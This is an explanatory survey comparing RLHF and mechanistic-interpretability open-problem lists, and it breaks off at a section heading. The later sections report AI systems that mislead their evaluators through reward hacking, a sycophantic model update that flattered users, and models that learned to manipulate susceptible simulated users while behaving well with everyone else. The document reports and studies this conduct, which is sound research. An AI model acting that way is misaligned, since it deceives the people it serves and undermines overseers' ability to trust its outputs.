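# Open-problem lists for RLHF and mechanistic interpretability, 2023–2025

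## The two research areas and the lists compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations by which a neural network produces its behaviour. Both are part of the wider effort to make AI systems safe. Developers design a language model's training process, but the model's abilities emerge from training, and in almost all cases nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Developers therefore use RLHF to steer the model's behaviour, and interpretability researchers try to work out the mechanisms that produce it.

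Between 2023 and 2025, researchers in both areas published long lists of open problems. The main list for RLHF is *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023). Its counterpart for interpretability is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

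In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers call the system's rule for choosing outputs the policy. Someone has to write the formula for the reward, and a careless formula can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well but fails to do what its designer wanted. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Chatbots are harder still, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF relies instead on people's judgement, since they can usually recognise a helpful answer when they see one.

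Casper and colleagues trace the idea behind RLHF to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose. Kaufmann and colleagues date its modern form to two 2011 papers on learning from comparisons between behaviours. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the current procedure in 2017, and by 2023 the developers of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat all used it.

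Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The starting model, so far trained only to continue text, writes two replies. Reply A is that the rice keeps for a few days and should be cooled quickly. Reply B is a confident claim that it keeps for two weeks.

The first step is to collect feedback. An evaluator reads both replies and picks A. Casper and colleagues treat the outputs as samples from the starting model $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters. The feedback depends on the evaluator, the outputs shown (here the pair of replies) and random noise.

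Next, developers fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an output. They adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make a total loss as small as possible. The total adds up, over every judgment in the dataset, how badly the reward model's scores fit that judgment, and it includes a regulariser, a term that restrains overfitting. For pairwise comparisons Casper and colleagues suggest a cross-entropy loss. Write $\hat{r}_\phi(x)$ for the score that the reward model gives to an output $x$. In its usual form, the loss for a pair in which the evaluator preferred $x^+$ to $x^-$ is

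$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\phi(x^+) - \hat{r}_\phi(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply. If the reward model gives reply A 1.2 and reply B 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the evaluator's choice, A, is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17, so training raises A's score relative to B's. Only the gap enters the formula, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for whether the evaluator was right. If most evaluators had found reply B's assurance convincing, training would have given B the higher score.

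Finally, developers train the policy against the reward model. In the general form that Casper and colleagues give, the new policy should maximise the average score of its own outputs plus a second regulariser, typically a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a common choice of penalty, the objective for a new policy $\pi'$ is

$$J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi'}\Big[\hat{r}_\phi(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi'(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)}\Big].$$

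The penalty on an output grows as its probability rises above its starting value, and the constant $\beta$ scales that penalty. The policy that maximises this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(x)\, e^{\hat{r}_\phi(x)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A or B. With the gap of 0.8 and $\beta = 0.4$, the ideal new policy favours A by about 7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it favours A by about 3,000 to 1. The developers' choice of $\beta$ therefore reflects how much they trust the reward model, and a low value magnifies the reward model's mistakes as well as its successes.

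In practice, developers repeat the three steps or run them at the same time. The formulas also assume a single human whose wishes fit one reward function, whereas a real project hires many evaluators who differ from one another. Casper and colleagues warn that their framework differs from reality in several ways, and many of the problems on their list arise from these differences.

RLHF has a narrow and a wide definition. Casper and colleagues apply the term to methods that combine all three processes. Kaufmann and colleagues also concentrate on methods with a reward model, but they count methods that train a policy directly on human feedback, without a reward model, as RLHF too. The difference matters because the 2023 list defines a fundamental problem as one that only a method outside RLHF could overcome. A remedy that drops the reward model would be outside RLHF on the narrow definition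 but inside it on the wide one.

### Mechanistic interpretability

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron outputs a number, called its activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would represent one recognisable thing, so that a list of what each neuron represented would explain the network.

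A single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars (Bereska and Gavves, 2024, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*). Researchers therefore speak of features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents internally, whether or not any single neuron matches them. Bereska and Gavves offer two definitions. The first defines features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. The second defines them as whatever a network would assign to individual neurons if it had neurons to spare, so it depends on a larger, hypothetical network. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no satisfying formal definition.

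Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why neurons and features come apart. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which works because few features are active at once. Bereska and Gavves explain it with a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. The model squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

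$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_x \sum_i a_i (x_i - x_i')^2.$$

$W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a bias, ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With five features and only two dimensions, the five feature directions can be spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the values before the bias are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far features. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU leaves the active feature at 0.69 and sets the others to zero. The network has stored five features in two dimensions with a modest loss of accuracy.

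When two features that are not neighbours are active together, each partly cancels the other and the bias removes what is left of both. The output for the feature between them is 0.31, so the network's output includes a feature that was absent and omits the two that were present. Superposition is useful when such collisions are rare, and the toy model represents more features as they become sparser. Anyone interpreting the network may therefore have to find far more meaningful directions than there are axes, and those directions need not line up with any axis.

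Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of interpreting a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. Superposition makes decomposition difficult. The obvious parts are neurons, layers and attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text), but heads, like neurons, mix several jobs. Standard statistical methods for finding structure in activations cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, so they are unsuitable if the superposition hypothesis is right. By 2025, the most popular alternative was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary.

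Researchers can describe a part of a model by what activates it or by what effects it has. The simplest technique is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share, but this can easily mislead. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT, in which people gave the same direction in activation space dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Intervening on the model gives firmer evidence. For example, a researcher runs a model on a prompt about the capital of France, replaces one internal activation with the value it had for the capital of Italy, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, the replaced component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test can't detect what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer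 is a city.

Validation means treating the description as a hypothesis and checking whether it predicts anything. In one demanding test, Nick Cammarata and colleagues interpreted the curve-detecting parts of an image model, then replaced some of them with simple handmade substitutes. Cruder tests can mislead. When researchers delete a certain important attention head from the language model GPT-2 Small, a later head takes over its function, so performance drops by less than the deleted head had contributed. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

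These three steps are called reverse engineering, which starts with the network's parts and works out their roles. In concept-based work, the researcher instead starts with a concept and looks for parts of the network that correspond to it, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the concept from the network's activations. Probes take little compute, but they can succeed on information that the network never uses, and they can only find concepts that someone thought to look for. Results also depend on how the researcher defines the concept, as work on a model that learned to play the board game Othello shows. Kenneth Li and colleagues probed the model for black and white pieces and needed a non-linear probe to recover the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later probed for "one's own" and "the opponent's" pieces, and a linear probe was enough.

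Sharkey and colleagues argue for reverse engineering using examples like the small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, so no one would have written a probe for it beforehand.

In practice, researchers mix the two approaches. Bereska and Gavves define a circuit as a sub-graph of the network made up of features and the weights that connect them. To find one, researchers usually start with a human concept by choosing a task, such as working out who received the gift in a sentence. They then reverse engineer the model by testing which components it needs for that task. They judge the circuit by how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour, whether it contains needless parts and whether it leaves out parts that matter.

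As with RLHF, the boundary of mechanistic interpretability differs between lists. Bereska and Gavves treat concept-based interpretability as a separate, top-down paradigm and reserve "mechanistic" for bottom-up work. Sharkey and colleagues include both approaches in the field, so they list the weaknesses of probes among its open problems.

### The documents

The earliest list is Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in December 2022. He wrote it mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to start. By July 2024 he had added a notice that the series was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it does not mention sparse autoencoders. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is much broader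 and covers interpretability, training methods, and social and political problems.

| Document | Date and journal version | Authors | Purpose | Size | Sorting principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | December 2022; online posts | 1 | Give newcomers concrete problems to work on | 200 problems, nine categories | Research topic, then difficulty from A to D |
| Casper and colleagues | July 2023; TMLR 2023 | 32 | Survey the flaws of RLHF, ways to supplement it, and disclosure standards | Four groups of problems | Step of the RLHF process, then "tractable" or "fundamental" |
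| Kaufmann and colleagues | December 2023; TMLR, July 2025 | 4 | Give an overview of RLHF methods, theory and uses | Nine chapters in the preprint | Stage of the RLHF process |
| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024; TMLR, September 2024 | 42 | Set a research agenda for the safety of language models | 18 challenges, over 200 questions | Scientific understanding, development methods, sociotechnical problems |
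| Bereska and Gavves | April 2024; TMLR 2024 | 2 | Introduce the field and its bearing on safety | Eight sections | Concepts, methods, relevance to safety, challenges |
| Sharkey and colleagues | January 2025; TMLR, September 2025 | 29 | Set out the frontier and the problems that deserve priority | Three groups of problems, about 36 pages | Methods by research step, applications by goal, sociotechnical problems |

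TMLR is the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Author numbers are counted from the names on each document, and the nine categories from the topics in Nanda's introductory post. Four of the six documents are strictly open-problem lists, written mainly to state what remains unsolved. The other two are general reviews that also discuss limits. Kaufmann and colleagues refer readers who want the debate over RLHF's pitfalls to the 2023 list. Later surveys of interpretability include *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

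The gap between preprint and journal publication matters when checking a list against later results. The paper by Kaufmann and colleagues appeared in a journal about nineteen months after its first preprint, and the text changed in between. The lists are also not independent. Stephen Casper is named on three of the six documents and Nanda on two. Seven people are named on both the 2023 RLHF list and the broad 2024 list, so some of the agreement between those two comes from the same people repeating their views.

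Two questions apply to every document in the table. The first is what makes a problem fundamental. Casper and colleagues mean a limit of RLHF that no improvement within the method would fully fix. Anwar and colleagues call a challenge "foundational" when assuring safety would be very difficult without overcoming it, and they deliberately favoured challenges that are ripe for research. A foundational challenge in their sense can therefore be quite soluble. A fundamental limit of RLHF, in turn, might be harmless if another safety measure compensates for it. Nanda's grades instead measure roughly how much time and planning a project would take.

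The other question is how the authors present disagreement, including disagreement with their own views. They may name the people on each side, mention briefly that a point is disputed, or write as though their own choice of method were settled. They can do more than one of these in a single document. Sharkey and colleagues report that one group of researchers found that a particular kind of intervention is prone to produce illusory mechanisms, and that another group contests the finding. About fifteen pages earlier, they call reverse engineering "necessary" in the heading of their case for it.

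## How the 2023 RLHF survey separates tractable from fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by what a solution would require. They call a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The labels do not measure how soon anyone will solve a problem, and a serious tractable problem can stay unsolved for years. They also do not measure harm, since a fundamental problem can be harmless in a product where little depends on the answers.

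The preprint twice misstates what follows from this test. Section 3 and Appendix B both say that improvements to RLHF can alleviate many fundamental problems, but that these problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF". This should read "could not". The next sentence advises developers to avoid fundamental problems by not using RLHF or to compensate for them with other safety measures, which would be odd advice if RLHF could fix them. The discussion section correctly says that RLHF cannot fully solve these problems, and Casper's September 2023 summary of the paper likewise says that some problems "cannot fully be solved". Anyone who quotes the definition from section 3 or Appendix B will state the opposite of the intended meaning.

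### The 23 labels

The authors group the problems by training step and give a short reason for each label in Appendix B. The table paraphrases those reasons. The authors call cases close to the line between tractable and fundamental "marginal."

| Stage | Problem | Label | Reason in Appendix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | It is hard to find representative evaluators and get good feedback from them | Tractable | Better selection and training of evaluators |
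| Human feedback | Some evaluators have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training of evaluators |
| Human feedback | Individual evaluators can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Human feedback | Evaluators make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable (marginal) | Mistakes never vanish, but better working conditions and quality checks address them |
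| Human feedback | Evaluators see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the policy observes, though perhaps not in an easily understood form |
| Human feedback | Humans cannot evaluate difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited, so a solution must stop using human feedback as RLHF does |
| Human feedback | Policies can mislead humans and so game their evaluations | Fundamental | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially under optimisation pressure |
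| Human feedback | Data collection can introduce harmful biases | Tractable | Better data curation |
| Human feedback | The quality of feedback trades off against its cost | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Human feedback | The richness of feedback trades off against efficiency | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to represent with a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) | Better modelling helps, but nobody can model context perfectly, and values may not fit a reward function |
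| Reward model | A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This is a limit of AI alignment itself rather than of RLHF |
| Reward model | Reward models can generalise badly even from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot capture an infinite range of cases, and deployment always differs from training |
| Reward model | Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | While the reward model is imperfect, hacking remains possible |
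| Reward model | Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Developers can carry out thorough, expensive evaluations |
| Policy | Optimising policies effectively is still hard | Tractable | Advances in reinforcement learning |
| Policy | Adversaries can exploit policies | Tractable (marginal) | Certified robustness has proved out of reach in practice, but robust optimisation can address the problem |
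| Policy | Policies can fail in deployment even after perfectly correct rewards in training | Fundamental (marginal) | The same reason as for reward models that generalise badly |
| Policy | Optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power | Fundamental | Power is a useful means for agents |
| Policy | The pretrained model introduces biases | Tractable | Better base models |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning contributes to mode collapse, a loss of variety in outputs | Tractable | Forms of reinforcement learning that match a chosen distribution |
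| Joint training | Training both models together shifts the data | Tractable | Synchronous learning or other strategies |
| Joint training | It is hard to use feedback efficiently without the policy overfitting | Tractable | Better training methods |

Appendix B of the survey lists 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental. The survey is inconsistent about reward models that generalise badly, calling the problem tractable in the text of Section 3 but fundamental in Appendix B. If it is counted as tractable, the totals become 14 and 9.

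Eight of the ten fundamental problems arise in the first two stages, and both joint-training problems are tractable, even though the authors regard joint training as the source of difficulties "rather unique to RLHF". If developers keep collecting feedback on the policy's latest outputs, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and those it underrates disappear, so errors can accumulate. If developers fit the reward model only once, the policy drifts towards outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers have to manage both dangers only when they train both a reward model and a policy, but the authors think they can do so with fresh feedback at suitable intervals and better methods. A problem can therefore be peculiar to RLHF without being fundamental, and many of the fundamental problems also affect other methods.

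### What leaving RLHF would change

The survey defines RLHF narrowly, as a method that uses human feedback, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Developers could depart from it by replacing human evaluators with a program that checks answers, having people reward outputs directly during training instead of using a reward model, or replacing reinforcement learning with supervised learning on good examples. Each change removes a different source of trouble, and the survey's definition of a fundamental problem does not specify which change a solution needs.

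The definition also does not separate problems specific to RLHF from problems that no method can overcome. Both count as fundamental, but switching from RLHF to another method would not help developers avoid the second kind. For each of the ten fundamental problems, a reader can check whether the reason given in Appendix B would still apply after the switch.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" concludes that, for tasks too hard for people to evaluate, a solution would have to stop using human feedback in the way that RLHF does. This is feasible where something other than a person can check the answer, as when a program verifies a mathematical proof, but no program can settle whether a long historical essay is fair. Training on experts' demonstrations does not help much, since the experts' talent limits the quality of what they demonstrate.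 AI assistants could help people to evaluate, but developers would have to ensure that the assistants are aligned. In three experiments the paper cites, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10, 22 and 46 per cent of cases.

The other problem of judgement is that a policy can learn to mislead its evaluators. The survey classifies this as fundamental because human fallibility can't be fully overcome, yet it says almost the same about simple mistakes, which it labels tractable. The difference is optimisation pressure. If evaluators err independently in one judgement out of five, a majority vote among five of them is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. Extra votes don't help against an answer that misleads everyone, and reinforcement learning favours such answers because they earn reward. Replacing RLHF with supervised training on a fixed set of human-written answers removes that pressure,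 and with it the worst of the problem, although the policy can still pick up the writers' false beliefs.

### The price of richer feedback

The next two reasons are about cost. Long chatbot conversations, for example, take more effort to collect and judge than short ones, and the survey describes the trade-off between cost and quality as unavoidable in practice. Switching from RLHF to another method does not avoid this trade-off if people still supply the data. Demonstrations usually take more effort and expertise to provide than judgements do.

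"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" treats the cost of evaluating reward models differently from the cost of collecting feedback. It labels evaluation a tractable problem because developers can carry out "thorough and expensive evaluations". By the same reasoning, developers could pay for better feedback. A developer with twice the money would still have to choose between more judgements and richer ones, which could be a defence of the labels, but almost any research that collects data from people involves the same trade-off.

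To illustrate the trade-off between richness and efficiency, the authors describe two types of action. The evaluator always recognises an action of type A as worth 1. The evaluator recognises an action of type B as worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlooks its value in the other 60 per cent and judges it to be worth 0. The average judged value of B is

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4,$$

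or four times the value of A. If the overlooked value is real, B's true average is higher still. In a direct comparison, however, A wins 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the reward model cannot tell the two sorts of B apart. The pairwise loss from the previous section is then smallest when the predicted probability that A wins is 0.6, which gives

$$\hat{r}_\phi(A) - \hat{r}_\phi(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

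The policy learns to prefer A. It would do so even if the evaluator valued the recognised cases of B at 10,000, because a comparison records which option won but not by how much, and B's median judged value would still be 0. This is why *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that comparisons lead to high median performance rather than high average performance.

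The mistake comes from one type of feedback, and RLHF allows others. If evaluators give each action a score, B averages 4, A averages 1, and a reward model that fits the scores ranks B first. The rest of the training process need not change. But according to the survey, people calibrate scores poorly, scoring takes more thought than comparing, and annotators are less consistent with one another. B also wins only if the evaluator scores its recognised cases above 2.5. If the evaluator's scale stopped at 2, B would average 0.8 and lose again.

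Developers could also keep comparisons but show evaluators batches of actions. With ten actions of each type, the total judged value of the B batch exceeds that of the A batch about 95 per cent of the time, but the evaluator must inspect twenty actions to make one comparison. This is still RLHF, and it is a clear case of the trade-off because developers can correct the error by spending more effort on each piece of feedback.

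Other types of feedback also have drawbacks. Corrections take a lot of effort and depend on the evaluator's skill. Labels are quick to give, but the options may omit the one the evaluator has in mind. Comments in ordinary language can hold the most information, but a reward model must handle imprecise wording and differences in usage between cultures. As of 2023, techniques for inferring rewards from language had not been applied to large language models.

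Changing the method would not by itself correct the A/B mistake. If developers trained a policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, A would still win 60 per cent of them. The mistake is a limit of simple comparisons, even outside RLHF, and the trade-off behind it exists wherever people provide the information.

### One person's values and many people's

The 2023 RLHF survey casts doubt on whether a reward function can fully represent even one person's values, which change over time and depend on context. It also cites work that questions the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a numerical reward can express any goal.

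Part of this problem yields to better modelling. In Appendix A the authors propose a fuller description of feedback than the standard one,

$$y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\ \mathcal{H}_j,\ c_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the feedback, $v(\pi_\theta, x_i)$ is what the evaluator actually sees of output $x_i$, $\mathcal{H}_j$ is the particular evaluator and $c_i$ is the context. Developers can record some of these things and remain within RLHF. They can't record every relevant feature of the context, which is why the authors call the case marginal but still label it fundamental. A method without a reward function would escape the doubts about the reward hypothesis. It would still have to learn how a person's wishes change with the circumstances.

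The difficulty grows when evaluators disagree. In three studies cited in the survey, annotators agreed with each other and with the researchers between 63 and 77 per cent of the time. Standard reward models treat such disagreement as noise. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer and 40 per cent prefer another, the reward model learns the same gap of 0.41 as in the A/B example. With the penalty constant $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the ideal policy favours the majority's answer by about 58 to 1, a far larger margin than the 60–40 split among evaluators.

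Pooled comparisons can also hide what people have in common. If half of the evaluators rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Everyone's second choice is Y in the first case and X in the second, so the natural compromise differs even though the pooled data are identical. Zhibing Zhao and colleagues proved more generally in 2016 that binary preferences alone cannot identify a mixture of reward functions.

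Developers can reduce this problem within RLHF by recording who made each judgement, which lets them tell the two groups apart. The survey lists several methods that model evaluators individually. But no training method can satisfy two groups that want incompatible things, and Appendix B acknowledges that this is a limit of AI alignment in general. By the survey's own account, then, one of its ten fundamental problems would remain even if developers abandoned RLHF. The survey compares this with democracy, which also fails to reconcile everyone's preferences but tends to be more acceptable than less democratic alternatives. The comparison suggests that a fair procedure for combining preferences may matter more here than a better algorithm.

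### Finite data, reward hacking and power

The 2023 RLHF survey gives the same reason, in the same words, for why reward models can generalise badly from correct labels and why policies can fail in deployment after training on perfectly correct rewards. No finite sample can perfectly represent a distribution with infinitely many possible cases, and the cases met in deployment will always differ from those in training. The survey classes both problems as fundamental.

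This reason holds for any system that learns from examples. Abandoning reward models removes the first problem in name, since no reward model is left to generalise badly, but the policy still has to generalise from a finite set of demonstrations or direct judgements. The second problem does not depend on RLHF's feedback, since it assumes every reward was correct. In a scenario from Rohin Shah and colleagues, cited in the survey, a system trained with RLHF learns to pursue the mechanism that delivers its rewards instead of the intended goal. If the two coincided during training, correct rewards would not reveal the difference.

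Section 3 contains a separate argument about reward models. Several reward functions can fit the feedback equally well, even with unlimited data of the same kind. A different kind of feedback might show which one is right, and developers could collect it while still using RLHF.

The survey's labels for adversarial attacks and bad generalisation are both marginal, and the reasons given are so similar that either label could easily have been different. The survey classes adversarial attacks as tractable because robust optimisation can address them, though it notes that certified protection against realistic attacks has so far proved unattainable. It classes bad generalisation as fundamental, even though it says that better sampling can and should address the problem.

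Reward hacking is more closely tied to RLHF itself. The reward model is always an imperfect substitute for what people want, partly because developers train it to predict approval, and people can approve of things that do them no good. Strong optimisation exploits the difference. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. The survey also cites theoretical work by Joar Skalse and colleagues, who showed that substitutes no policy can hack are very rare in complex environments, and by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who proved that under mild conditions one should expect reward hacking by default.

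To avoid reward hacking, a developer has to stop optimising hard against an imperfect measure, for which supervised learning on carefully chosen examples is one option. Replacing human feedback with a handwritten reward doesn't solve the problem, as the game-playing agents in the previous section show. Generating many outputs and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest avoids reinforcement learning, but it still selects for the reward model's errors.

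The last fundamental problem arises only because power is useful to agents. The survey's example is a question-answering model with an incentive to influence people to avoid difficult subjects. Human approval can create that incentive, but the general argument applies to agents pursuing many kinds of goals, wherever those goals come from. A method would avoid the problem only by producing something that does not pursue goals in this way.

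### A soft line and its use

Casper and colleagues write that their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems "is soft". Their September 2023 summary likewise contrasts "relatively tractable" problems with "more fundamental" ones. They consider five of the 23 problems marginal, two of which they class as tractable and three as fundamental. If every marginal problem could be classed either way, the number of fundamental problems could range from 7 to 12.

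This defence is partly reasonable. Few practical classifications have sharp edges, and the authors gave their reasons case by case so that readers could disagree. But a soft boundary only explains cases where it is unclear how far better methods could go. It does not explain the conflict between people, which the authors do not call marginal, yet describe as a limit of alignment itself. That case shows that "fundamental" can mean either that RLHF cannot solve a problem or that RLHF causes it, though the definition supports only the first meaning.

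A commenter on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the LessWrong forum post announcing the survey, asked whether the survey's case for transparency applied more to RLHF than to other safety techniques. An author replied that the main advantages of transparency were not unique to RLHF, although some of the details that developers should disclose were. The fundamental problems could be described in much the same way, as largely shared with other techniques but specific to RLHF in some details.

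The label "fundamental" identifies the problems for which developers need something besides RLHF. The survey offers two responses: avoid the problem by using another method, or compensate for it with other safeguards. By the reasoning above, switching methods achieves little for about six of the ten fundamental problems, so compensating for them is the only real option. These are the two trade-offs (as long as people supply the data), the conflict between people, the two failures of generalisation and the tendency to seek power.

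*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends several layers of protection that fail in different ways, so that one layer catches what another misses. Such layers may be hard to find, the survey acknowledges, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. When choosing them, knowing why a problem was labeled tractable or fundamental is more useful than the label itself. If a policy fails on unfamiliar inputs, a second model trained on similar data may fail on the same ones, whereas a detector that flags unusual inputs could help. If a policy has learned to mislead evaluators, having more of them read its answers adds little, and evidence about its internal workings might add more. For conflicts between groups, the survey draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

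Developers also need such safeguards for problems labeled tractable, because the reasons for that label are mostly improvements that someone could make in future, and developers have to release systems with the methods available now. In his summary, Casper listed encoded biases and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) among the failures of deployed language models. Both fall under problems that the survey labels tractable. He added that many of the failures had escaped the companies' own safety evaluations before release.

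## How the RLHF labels have fared against later results

Calling a problem "fundamental" is a claim about every possible form of RLHF, so a complete remedy within RLHF would refute it, but one badly behaved system cannot confirm it. A "tractable" problem is one for which such a remedy is within reach, and a few years of failure do not refute that. Most experiments since 2023 are therefore better evidence about the reasons Casper and colleagues gave for the labels than about the labels themselves.

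### Evaluators who can be misled

The 2023 claim is that a policy trained on human approval can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used RLHF to train two small language models, one to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and the other to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

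| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were barely more correct than before. In the first row, the evaluators' judgments became less accurate than chance. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue for wrong answers more consistently. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

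Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the question-answering experiment was badly flawed. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the policy received only about 480 of them during training. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

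Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text. But in a control run that cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking did not return, so missing text alone can't explain the hacking. They did not repeat the human study, and they examined the programming task only briefly, finding that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

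Wen and his co-authors replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that truncation is common outside the largest laboratories, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check it. The second point is hard to reconcile with their own study, in which the human evaluators had the story.

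If the critique is right, much of the question-answering result belongs under a different problem on the 2023 list, the tractable problem of evaluators seeing only part of the situation. Accuracy rose to 72 per cent largely because the models saw the full story.

A commercial product provides better evidence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish how much each change contributed. In its first statement,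 quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI also relied on user approval when deciding whether to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Casper and colleagues had warned that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, "training and evaluation failures will be correlated". Their warning was about evaluating reward models, a problem they label tractable.

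Averages can hide this kind of failure. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what the reward encourages, but not how often real people would be manipulated. Carroll, also an author of the 2023 survey and of the critique of Wen and colleagues, accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. He questions how much ordinary training on ratings from paid evaluators, rather than users, leads models to do so.

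### Evaluators with AI help

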